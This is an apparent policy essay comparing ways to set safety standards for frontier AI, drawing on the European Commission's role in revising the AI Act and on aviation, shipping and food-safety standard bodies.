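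A government agency would face the same choices. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would put enforcement under a new official at the Commerce Department and leave CAISI out. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an early analysis that condemned the bill because the regulator could change its thresholds. Voters can at least hold an administration responsible for where it sets them, and courts can review an agency's rules, while a private body with no overseer would answer mainly to its members.

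### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to AFP, Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Common standards can keep rivals out because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while a company with $200 million would spend 10%. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small developers. But a challenger would then face the full cost just as it became good enough to compete with the leaders.

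The objection gets stronger when safety standards come with an agreement to slow down. Competition law normally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In September Amodei asked that AI companies be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, and Hassabis's plan would let the standards body organise one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

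Supporters have a good argument that a slowdown binding only the leading laboratories would do the opposite of what a cartel wants, because it would give Cohere and Meta time to catch up. A slowdown would be more worrying if it also covered challengers, or if it let the leaders keep their best models for their own use while everyone waited. Rivals can also agree on how to test a model without agreeing on when to release it. Companies already write standards together in ISO's committees without needing permission to delay products.

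Federal oversight would be another safeguard, because an agency could reject a standard whose main effect was to shut out competitors. Zuckerberg and Huang's objections helped stall the version that included this oversight, and the remaining version is more open to Gomez's charge.

*Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and expects the response to be global. In November, Cohere signed a declaration with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments that committed them to common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. Gomez has a commercial reason to oppose the plan, because Cohere competes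 with the companies behind it, but his willingness to accept common standards elsewhere suggests that his objection to who writes them is sincere.

### Leaving each company responsible

Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated approach. He argues that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it can train its models safely. He expects companies that neglect safety to fall behind because users won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions. Companies also face "significant" legal liability if their models cause harm. He notes that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to improve its security without asking competitors to do the same.

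One argument against any central body is that a company knows its own models better than any outsider does, and if it alone decides when to release them, nobody else can share the blame for a bad decision. A developer whose model has passed an official test can use the result to deflect blame. A single standard also spreads its authors' mistakes to every company at once. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who favour a central body, concede that there is no settled science of how to assess frontier models, which makes it risky to commit everyone to one method now.

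Zuckerberg also argued in an August essay that the benefits and power of advanced AI should not end up with a handful of companies, institutions or governments (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). A body that could decide which models go on sale would hold a great deal of power, even if it used that power well.

Current American policy is close to his position. In September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta, signed a White House accord under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The accord creates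 no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes standards | The body, at first with companies' help | The body | Each company, with regular joint meetings |
| Who tests models | The body, with federal agencies | Outside organisations, perhaps also the body | Each company and its outside auditor |
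| Government's role | Oversight | None at the start | Signatory, with no new regulation |
| Obligation to take part | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the US | Not settled | Voluntary |

Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Two companies could both report a clean audit after very different tests, and a customer could not compare them. Ro Khanna, the congressman who wants a federal agency, dismisses the whole approach, saying that Zuckerberg drafted the pledge, that it has no penalties or timeline, and that nobody lets airlines certify their own planes (Khanna, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which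 mentions no penalty for missing these dates.

The economic weakness of Zuckerberg's argument is that his two incentives cover only some kinds of harm. Users will avoid an agent that disobeys them, but a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers would want one that obeys. Liability should deal with harm to others, provided the victims can collect. In the invented figures from the first section, the basic test costs 10 and prevents harm worth 16. A company that had to pay for the test and compensate every victim in full would run it. If victims could recover less than 62.5% of their losses, because they lived abroad or couldn't prove which model was responsible, skipping the test would be cheaper.

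Meta's own record shows that liability can be expensive. Thomas reports that the company had recently agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. But a settlement comes after the alleged harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei and Hassabis fear.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. This supports Zuckerberg's claim that a laboratory can act without an industry-wide agreement. But Amodei added that six weeks is a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company might accept such a delay once but would find it hard to pause for a year over a safety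 problem that its competitors were ignoring.

### Several standard-writers instead of one

Governments could also choose a middle course between a single body and none, and let several organisations write standards. Zuckerberg's call for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators" is about testing, but the argument also applies to writing standards. One organisation may notice a danger that another overlooks. An organisation that refuses to revise an outdated test can't block change, because others are free to offer a replacement.

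Competition also reduces a proposer's power over the result, as the seven-state example shows. With a status quo of 24, a sole proposer that wanted 70 could get 56 adopted by simple majority. If a second body could offer 25, state 40 would prefer it, because 25 is 15 points from its goal and 56 is 16 points away. The first body would have to lower its proposal to 54 to win back that vote. If the two bodies kept making counteroffers, they would end up at 40, the result the states would choose for themselves.

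This works because the states choose between the proposals. If each AI company can choose which standard to follow, the bodies compete for companies instead, and the easiest standard has an advantage. Credit ratings are a better warning about competing bodies than about a single body, because bond issuers could switch agencies. The accord has the same weakness if each company picks its own auditor.

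Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, would prevent this by having government set a minimum. In its framework (ARI, 2026), a regulator writes the standards using industry practice, its own analysis and independent research, and can never lower them below a level already set. Several organisations could still compete to test models or to offer stricter standards, but a company couldn't choose one below the minimum. Because standards could not be lowered, the regulator could not undo a mistake, and companies might have to keep running a costly test that turned out to measure nothing useful.

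## Does a sole proposer serve the shared interest? The record of the European Commission

Much of the argument over a sole proposer's motives relies on theory, or on evidence from bodies that lack an exclusive right to propose. The European Commission has held something close to that right since the 1950s. The EU treaties require it to promote the general interest of the Union, while the ministers who vote on its proposals answer to national parliaments. If a sole proposer moves results towards the shared interest, the effect should appear in EU law.

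The comparison with an AI body is closer for the voting rules than for the people who use them. Kassim's *The European Commission* describes the Commission as a hybrid, with a permanent administration and a political College of commissioners at the top. The College has one commissioner from each member state, each in charge of a policy area.

### The right to propose, alter and withdraw

Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may pass a law only "on the basis of a Commission proposal", unless the treaties provide otherwise. Parliament and all 27 governments together could not amend the AI Act without a Commission proposal. They can ask for one, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.

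The Commission's sole right to propose EU laws has few exceptions. Article 289 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2020) allows some laws to start with a group of member states, Parliament, the European Central Bank, the Court of Justice or the European Investment Bank. Police and criminal justice cooperation is the main field in which a group of member states can start a law.

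Parliament and the Council of ministers decide most EU laws together. The Council can usually adopt a Commission proposal by a qualified majority (55% of the states with 65% of the population), but under Article 293 it can amend the proposal only unanimously. Fifteen states, if they are populous enough, can therefore accept a text that all 27 would have to agree to change. Tsebelis modelled this asymmetry. The Commission may also alter its own proposal at any time until the Council has acted, so it can rewrite a clause late in the talks to win a missing vote.

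The Commission's power to withdraw a proposal is more contentious. The Commission once proposed to take over decisions on emergency financial aid to countries outside the EU, which Parliament and the Council had been making case by case. The two institutions agreed to keep those decisions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in May 2013, and the Council challenged the withdrawal in court.

In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the Commission's reasons for withdrawing a proposal but held that the power to withdraw is not a veto. The Commission may withdraw a proposal when an amendment would defeat the proposal's purpose. The judges thought the amendment in this case would have done so, because the proposal was meant to speed up aid. The Commission must take lawmakers' concerns into account before withdrawing a text, tell them why it is doing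 so, and support its reasons with convincing evidence if they sue.

The ruling limits a tactic from the seven-state example, in which a body that wants a strictness of 30 withdraws its text to stop the states from raising the level to 40, because a stricter test hardly defeats the purpose of a proposal for a test. The Commission gained little from its victory, since aid decisions stayed with Parliament and the Council. It had used withdrawal, its strongest tool, to defend a power for itself, although Parliament had asked in 2003 for a law to speed up aid decisions.

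### How Parliament can get round the unanimity rule

The unanimity rule protects the Commission's text only for part of the procedure. Article 294 sets out the stages:

1. Parliament adopts a position on the proposal. If the Council approves that position, it becomes law. If not, the Council adopts a position of its own.
2. Parliament can then amend the Council's position. The Council needs unanimity to accept any amendment that the Commission opposes.
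3. If the Council does not accept all the amendments, a conciliation committee meets, with equal numbers from each side. A qualified majority of the Council's members and a majority of Parliament's can agree a joint text. The Commission attends as a mediator.
4. Parliament and the Council vote on the joint text, and a qualified majority is again enough in the Council.

Suppose the seven states face a status quo of 0, adoption takes five votes, and the Commission wants 70. The strictest standard that five states will accept is 60, so the Commission proposes 60 and the Council agrees. Parliament wants 45 and amends the text. The Commission objects, so the Council can accept the amendment only by unanimity, and states 60 and 70 refuse. In conciliation, though, five votes are enough for any joint text, and states 30 to 70 all prefer 45 to having no standard. The final figure depends on the bargaining,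 but changing the Commission's proposal of 60 no longer requires unanimity.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) explains that from the second reading onwards the Commission can neither amend nor withdraw its proposal, because the law then rests on the positions of Parliament and the Council. A Commission that holds out too long may therefore lose control of the text, which gives it a reason to settle early. The three institutions usually settle before the first reading ends, in informal talks known as trilogues. If the Commission accepts the compromise, the Council can adopt it by qualified majority.

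### Does the Commission get its way?

The main source of evidence is a project called Decision-making in the European Union. For each disputed issue in a proposal, researchers interview people who know the negotiations and place the outcomes that the Commission, Parliament and each government wanted on a scale. They can compare those positions with the law that passed. *A new dataset on decision-making in the European Union*, by Thomson, Arregui and colleagues, covers 331 disputed issues from 125 proposals that the Commission introduced between 1996 and 2008. A third version of the data, *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, has 363 issues from 141 proposals and runs to 2019. The newest, *DEU IV*, draws on 119 policy experts and adds 113 issues from the parliamentary term that ended in 2024.

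The Commission often wants something different from most governments. *Is the power of the European Commission underestimated?* reports that Robert Thomson's 2011 analysis of 125 proposals found that the Commission took radical positions compared with the member states. Many formal models assume that it wants more European integration than governments do, and more powers for itself. The paper calls this assumption somewhat "heroic" but says there is some evidence for it.

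A radical position fits both accounts of a sole proposer's motives. A body that counted spillovers would often ask for more common regulation than governments want, and so would one trying to enlarge its own role.

The Commission's positions also differ from what it achieves. In their first results, published in 2006, the project's founders compared several ways of predicting the final law. Models that treated the law as a compromise among all the parties did better than models based on the formal procedure. If the right to propose usually decided the result, the procedural models should have done better.

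Even a close match between the Commission's position and the law would be hard to interpret. In the seven-state example, a body that wants 70 proposes 36 when five states must agree, and 36 becomes law. A researcher would count this as a complete success if they recorded the body's position as 36, but as a large defeat if they recorded it as 70. The interviewers ask what the Commission really favoured, but their interviewees may know only what it proposed.

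The data also leave out every law that the Commission chose not to propose. This gatekeeping could be its greatest power, but the data cannot be used to measure how often it blocked change in this way.

### Whose interest do commissioners serve?

The treaties require commissioners to be independent of their governments. Thomson, in *National actors in international organizations* (2008), tested this by comparing the Commission's positions with those of the home state of the commissioner responsible for drafting each proposal. Where the Council could decide by qualified majority, the Commission agreed relatively closely with that state. A commissioner can plausibly favour one government more easily under this rule, because under unanimity any other government could veto a text that leaned too far towards that state.

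Governments choose the commissioners. Arndt Wonka collected data on all 185 commissioners appointed between January 1958 and March 2004, and found that governments tended to nominate members of their own parties who had already proved reliable in prominent political jobs. Wonka concluded that the Commission's views were unlikely to be consistently far from those of governments, since governments could pick people who broadly agreed with them.

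Egeberg (2013) judged the Commission to be more independent. He found that nationality plays only a minor role in how its staff behave and is one influence among many on commissioners. His findings are compatible with the less favourable ones, because officials could draft impartially while their commissioner favoured the home country on a few sensitive points. Agreement between a commissioner and a home government doesn't prove that the government applied pressure, since people from the same country and party may simply think alike.

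This matters more for AI than for most EU legislation. In the invented figures from the first section, the state that hosts the AI companies wanted no test, and every other state wanted one stricter than the shared interest required. If directors favoured their home states, a director from the host state and one from elsewhere would propose standards that differed far more than if the states had similar industries.

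### Leading or following

The political scientists Andrew Moravcsik and Mark Pollack gave the best-known opposing accounts of the Commission's influence. Moravcsik studied the major negotiations in which governments wrote and revised the EU treaties. He argued that governments had the ideas and information they needed and would have reached much the same bargains without the Commission's help.

Pollack saw the Commission as an agent whose influence depends on the rules and on what governments want. It is most powerful when a majority can adopt its text but only unanimity can change it, and when governments badly want to move away from the status quo. *Is the power of the European Commission underestimated?* cites his 2003 study of six policy areas as further support for the view that the Commission wants more integration than member states do.

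The two were partly describing different situations. The Commission has no exclusive right to propose when governments revise the treaties, so Moravcsik's evidence from those revisions cannot show that such a right is weak. His point about where ideas come from still applies to ordinary laws, because a formal proposal may simply put into legal language what national leaders have already requested.

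Both of the Commission's main proposals on AI followed such requests. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, national leaders asked the Commission in October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems, and it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its later proposal to revise the Act was part of a series of simplification packages that followed calls from EU leaders from October 2024 onwards, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2025 the leaders again asked for "ambitious simplification packages", including a digital one.

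Counting the proposals that began with a request would therefore be a poor way to tell who leads. When leaders ask for simplification, the Commission still chooses which duties to cut and by how much. A request for a specific change leaves it much less to decide. The Commission can also encourage a government to ask for something the Commission already wanted to propose.

### The 2025 proposal to revise the AI Act

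The revision of the AI Act is a useful test because the Commission's bargaining position was unusually strong. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that firms needed were late. Many governments and companies wanted a postponement, and only the Commission could propose one. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an unattractive status quo helps the proposer. The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, which left lawmakers less than nine months to act before the rules applied.

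Parliament and the Council still rewrote much of the proposal. The table compares the proposal, as Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it, with the law they adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems or 2 August 2028 for those built into products | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
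| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Firms lose their duty to ensure it; the Commission and member states promote it instead | Firms must take steps to support it, without guaranteeing a particular level |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban on AI systems intended to produce them, or that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards |
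| Systems in high-risk fields that their providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration, with less information required |
| Sensitive personal data used to correct bias | Wider use, with safeguards | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary |
| Marking of AI-generated content by existing systems | Six more months to comply | Four more months |
| Supervision of systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office | The AI Office, with exceptions that leave some cases to national authorities |
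| Machinery | No separate treatment | Mostly outside the AI Act, with comparable safety requirements to follow under machinery law |

The Commission had proposed that it would decide when the tools were ready, and so when the obligations began. Lawmakers removed that power and kept only the latest start dates the Commission had suggested. Companies got the longest delay the proposal allowed and knew when it would end. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for those two dates.

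The Commission proposed dropping the literacy duty, but lawmakers softened it instead, so firms still have some obligations. The Commission had estimated that all its changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with just over half coming from dropping this duty. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* advises firms to document their training, though they need not certify each employee.

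The new prohibitions are the clearest sign that a right to propose does not confine lawmakers to the subjects the proposer chose. Parliament and the Council both added them in response to "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The final law describes the ban partly as a way to address problems in implementing the AI Act, which was the stated purpose of the Commission's proposal. That wording would have made it harder to argue that lawmakers had strayed too far from the proposal. The Commission didn't object, and its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) welcomed the deal on 7 May, the day negotiators reached it.

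The negotiators' working document shows how the Commission's influence declined during the talks. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a 228-page table with parallel columns for the Commission's text, Parliament's changes, the Council's changes and the draft agreement. Many of the opening lines come straight from the Commission, an advantage any first drafter has. But one passage appears only in the draft agreement, and none of the three institutions had proposed it in its opening text. It allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where other product laws already give equal protection.

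The Commission could hardly have threatened to withdraw the proposal, because it wanted the postponement too, and without a new law the old date would have taken effect. That prospect put pressure on the Commission as well as on those voting on the proposal. A sole proposer gains from a deadline only if it minds missing it less than the others do.

The bargaining ended before the formal votes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a letter of 13 May in which the Council promised to approve the agreed text. Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

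The Commission kept control of whether and when anyone could reopen the AI Act. Civil society groups and trade unions had urged it not to reopen the Act, and the governments that wanted a delay could not have voted for one without its proposal. The Commission also got the delay, and several smaller simplifications survived.

It is harder to judge whether the Commission's text was closer to the shared interest than the lawmakers' version. Lawmakers were more protective than the Commission on registration, sensitive data and sexual images. They also moved some supervision back to national authorities, which might serve national interests or make better use of specialist regulators. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying its changes were "technical in nature". The European consumer organisation BEUC thought they went far beyond targeted changes. Without an assessment, it was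 hard to weigh the estimated savings against the protection people might lose.

On this occasion, at least, the Commission proposed looser rules at the leaders' request, rather than defending safety against governments that wanted less of it. The elected institutions then restored some of the safeguards.

### How far the record goes

The European Commission's record supports a modest version of the claim that a sole proposer serves the shared interest. The Commission takes positions that differ from those of most governments, and it controls whether and when the EU considers a law. There is much less evidence that it can impose those positions on the final text, and almost none that the resulting laws serve the shared interest better than laws governments would have made alone. Its positions can also lean towards a commissioner's home state, which contradicts the strongest version of the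 claim.

The Commission's record is also a limited guide to AI standard-setting. An international AI body might work without a parliament that could negotiate changes to its proposals, and its overseers might understand AI less well than EU ministers understand farming or transport. Both differences would give it more power than the Commission has, which it could use well or badly.

To settle the dispute, someone has to estimate the costs and the harm avoided. More data on positions and outcomes would not be enough, because a government's position shows what it wanted, not what would have been best for everyone.

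A better study would take a set of EU laws that deal with measurable cross-border harm. For each law, independent assessors would estimate what every state would gain or lose under the Commission's original text, the text most governments initially preferred, and the law as adopted. They would not know who favoured which version. *DEU IV* already records the starting positions and outcomes, so only the estimates are missing. If the Commission serves the shared interest, its text should usually produce the highest total net gain across states, and it should differ most from the governments' preferred text where spillovers are largest. A Commission seeking power would ask for more EU authority whether or not harm crossed borders.

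Exceptions within the EU could help isolate the effect of the Commission's exclusive right to propose laws. In police and criminal justice cooperation, either the Commission or a group of member states may propose a law, so researchers could compare the two sets of proposals under similar voting rules. They would have to account for states choosing what to propose, and probably picking laws they already agree on.

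The hardest part for AI would be estimating the harm avoided, since nobody has a long record of AI accidents under different safety rules. The first version of the study would work better on air pollution or food safety, where assessors could check their estimates against years of measurements.

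## How states respond to international standards they dislike

A member state that loses a vote on an EU law must still apply it, and the Court of Justice can fine a government that refuses. Most international standard-setting bodies cannot enforce their standards this way. If states can ignore a standard or leave the organisation, a technical body may control the whole text and still have little effect on what they do.

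In the seven-state example, with a status quo of 24 and a simple majority, a body that wants 70 gets a standard of 56. Suppose any state may opt out and apply the strictness it prefers, but loses access to foreign markets if it does, and dislikes that loss as much as being 20 points from its preference. State 40 is only 16 points from the standard, so it complies, as do states 50, 60 and 70. States 10, 20 and 30 are more than 20 points away and opt out. To keep state 10 in, the body could ask for no more than 30, but then states 60 and 70 would be more than 20 points away and would opt out instead. No single standard keeps all seven in. If states did not mind losing market access, each would follow its own preference, and if they disliked it as much as being 46 points away, all seven would accept 56.

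A standard-setting body's power depends on how much the states whose compliance matters most would lose by refusing its standards. For AI, these are the states that host the leading developers.

### Aviation: a right to differ, at a price

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In the text that PacLII, an online library of Pacific law, publishes, a technical standard goes through four steps:

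1. The Air Navigation Commission, made up of experts whom states nominate and the ICAO Council appoints, recommends changes to the convention's annexes, which contain the standards.
2. The Council, a group of states that the full membership elects every three years, adopts a change by a two-thirds vote.
3. The change takes effect within three months, or after a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.
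4. A state that will not comply notifies ICAO of the "differences" between its own practice and the standard, and the Council informs all the others. For an amendment, the state has 60 days from adoption.

ICAO's Council now has 36 members and ICAO has 193, so 24 governments can adopt a standard that it takes 97 to stop. An expert commission leads the process but does not have the sole right to propose standards. The convention lets the Council adopt a standard without the commission's recommendation and requires it to consider any matter that a member state refers to it, so the commission could not keep an obsolete standard in force just by declining to propose a change.

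Any state can file a difference, but it may then lose the main benefit of membership. Other states must recognise its airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If a certificate or licence records a shortfall, the aircraft or pilot may fly abroad only with the permission of each state they enter. A state can also leave ICAO on a year's notice, but it would then lose the guarantee of recognition for its whole fleet.

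ICAO's rule on recognising certificates is much harder on lax states than on strict ones. A government that wants more safety than ICAO requires can impose it on its own airlines without losing recognition of their certificates. But it must still recognise the certificates of foreign aircraft that meet only the minimum, so it cannot keep them out by setting a higher standard. An AI treaty that copied this rule would oblige the strictest states to admit models that met the treaty's minimum, even if they considered those models undertested.

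The United States enforces ICAO's minimum standards by limiting access to its own market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to those standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add services to the United States. In May 2021 the FAA announced that Mexico had failed. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023.

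The number of differences that states file would be a poor measure of compliance. It would include filings from states that exceed the minimum, which must also report that their practice differs, and miss states that fall short without reporting it. Audits like the FAA's are better evidence because they examine what a government does.

### Shipping: silence as consent

Amendments to early shipping treaties came into force only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them. According to the International Maritime Organization's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments instead wrote a new convention that included all the amendments.

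The new convention introduced tacit acceptance. A technical amendment counts as accepted after two years unless more than one third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage do, according to i-law, a legal database. The committee that adopts the amendment can set a different period of at least one year. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present, according to a guide from Shanghai Maritime University.

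Suppose a treaty has 150 parties. Under the old rule, 100 of them had to accept an amendment, so it failed if 51 did not. Under tacit acceptance, it still takes 51 governments to block an amendment, but they have to object, because those that do nothing count as being in favour. Amendments that failed under the old rule may have had few real opponents, since they could fail just because too many governments never got round to accepting them.

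Amendments to SOLAS, the ship safety treaty, take effect unless enough governments object, which favours whoever writes the text. A technical body that drafts a dull but costly amendment can expect most governments to let it through, while an opponent has to get a third of the members to object before the deadline. A government that objects in time can stay outside the amendment even if too few others join it, but its ships still face inspection in foreign ports. The International Maritime Organization cannot enforce the rules, but SOLAS requires port officers to keep a ship from sailing if its condition makes it dangerous.

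Changes to the first chapter of the SOLAS annex, which contains the general rules on surveys and certificates, still need governments' express acceptance rather than tacit acceptance. Governments were willing to let technical requirements change by default, but not the rules about who may inspect their ships. ICAO's annexes can likewise change without action by most states, but its *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) listed a decision to enlarge the Council from 33 members to 36 as adopted but not yet in force, because states first had to ratify it. Under an AI treaty, updates to test scores would probably take effect by default, while access to laboratories would need each government's consent.

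### Food: close votes and long refusals

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. Independent experts assess the risk of a substance, and member states vote on the limit if they cannot reach consensus. Codex standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules direct members to base their food safety measures on them, and a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful.

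In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for residues of five growth hormones in meat. Europe had banned such hormones in farm animals since 1988, according to a British minister (Hansard 1995). The commission's report on the session records that EU members asked to postpone the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

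The European Community's observer called the secret ballot regrettable and warned that the Community might rethink its participation in Codex. In the same meeting, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Spain dissociated themselves from the threat, and Britain from the observer's whole statement. Later that session, EU members won a vote, 33 to 31, to postpone residue limits for another drug, a growth hormone that raises cows' milk yield. Those limits were still on hold in 2012.

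The EU kept its hormone ban, and the United States and Canada challenged it at the WTO. The first panel of judges held that a measure "based on" Codex limits had to conform to them. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading because it would turn recommendations into binding rules without any sign that governments had intended it. But the EU still lost the case, and according to the Office of the US Trade Representative, the judges found that the ban was not rationally related to the EU's own risk assessments.

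Even then the EU did not lift the ban. From July 1999 the United States charged 100% duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, the arbitrators' estimate of the annual harm to American exports. Ten years later the two sides reached a compromise in which the EU gave duty-free access to more beef from animals raised without certain growth hormones. American farmers had to meet the European rule to use that access.

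The vote on ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean, was even closer. The US delegation's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (USDA, 2012) describes three ballots in a row. The commission voted 92 to 41 to vote in secret, 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision, and 69 to 67 to adopt limits for the drug. This time the EU had asked for the secret ballot. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* also reports seven abstentions.

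The experts had resolved nearly all the scientific questions about ractopamine, and the opposition rested mainly on consumers' concerns. The winners got a stricter limit than they wanted. Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* reports that the new limit for muscle meat was 10 parts per billion, while the United States allowed 30 in beef and 50 in pork. The limit was still useful to them because it made it easier to challenge countries that allowed no ractopamine.

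After Codex adopted an international limit on the drug ractopamine in 2012, the EU announced that it would keep banning the drug, including in imports (eFeedLink, *EU against international limit on ractopamine*, 2012). The European Commission argued that standards need universal acceptance if they are to apply universally (The Cattle Site, *EU Stands Firm on Ractopamine after Codex Decision*, 2012). That October, the Council of the EU formally regretted the adoption of an international standard by a majority of two, in conclusions that the pig-farming site 3tres3 (2012) reprinted.

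Taiwan has no vote at Codex. In 2012 its government said that Codex's decision on ractopamine would "only be used as reference", according to eFeedLink's *Codex decision will not stir Taiwan's US beef policy* (2012). The Codex standard had not changed by February 2026, when Taiwan signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to align its ractopamine limits with those of Codex, subject to its own risk assessments and the legislature's approval. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to allow U.S. ground beef* (2026) reports that the United States would lift its tariffs on 261 Taiwanese farm products in return.

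Governments also try to control what the experts may study. In 2012 the EU and others opposed putting zilpaterol, another growth promoter, on the list for expert assessment. They said an assessment would waste time and money because they would block consensus on any limit. Their objection failed because the drug met all the criteria for the list. In 2023 the commission adopted limits for zilpaterol by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions.

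Before that vote, Britain had proposed a footnote allowing governments to decline the limits. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), the United States and many others rejected it. They pointed out that the standard was already voluntary and argued that an explicit opt-out would devalue it. The dispute suggests that both sides thought a voluntary standard carried some weight.

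### What makes an unwelcome standard acceptable

In these cases, access to a large market changed governments' behaviour more reliably than losing a vote did. Whoever controls access to the market may not need an international standard at all. In May 2026 the EU decided to halt imports of Brazilian meat and other animal products from September because Brazil did not meet the EU's own rules on antimicrobial drugs, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian report *ЄС закриває ринок для Бразилії* (2026). The trade was worth about $1.8 billion a year. Brazil objected that it already met European standards, but The Pig Site's *Brazil tightens meat inspections to avoid EU import ban* (2026) reports that Brazil was introducing new inspection procedures by July.

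The EU's large market lets it resist others' standards and impose its own. A body with the sole right to propose standards would therefore have the most power over small states that depend on exports, and the least over the states whose firms it most needed to restrain.

Powerful states can also get extra influence over the text in advance, in exchange for joining. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) collects examples, but it is a rough note whose author relied partly on conversations with language models, so its details should be treated with caution. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, at first required important decisions to have American support plus 12.5% of the votes from other members. After 60 days without agreement, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European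 support. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but gave up some control for the diplomatic benefits of a shared one.

Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. Weighted votes can thus bring in a powerful state but drive away weaker ones, and Forethought's note lists lower compliance among their drawbacks.

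ICAO offers a milder concession. Its Assembly must give adequate representation on the Council to the states of chief importance in air transport, to the states that contribute most to navigation facilities, and to every major region. Each Council member has one vote, so a leading aviation power is sure to be heard but can still lose a vote. The convention also forbids anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on the Council. A similar rule would be useful to an AI body, but awkward to apply to governments that invest in their own AI companies.

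### Would any of this work for frontier AI?

The older regimes can tolerate opt-outs because a state that refuses a standard usually pays for it, and other states can protect themselves.

| Regime | How a state refuses | What refusing costs it | Who faces the extra risk from a lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Files a difference | Other states may reject its certificates | Mainly people who fly on its aircraft, since others can refuse them entry |
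| Shipping | Objects before the deadline | Inspection and detention in foreign ports | Crews, passengers and coasts on its ships' routes |
| Food | Keeps its own limit | Possible trade penalties, or lost exports | Mainly its own consumers, since importers can refuse the food |
| Frontier AI | Does not apply the standard to its developers | Little, unless other markets can exclude the models | People in any country |

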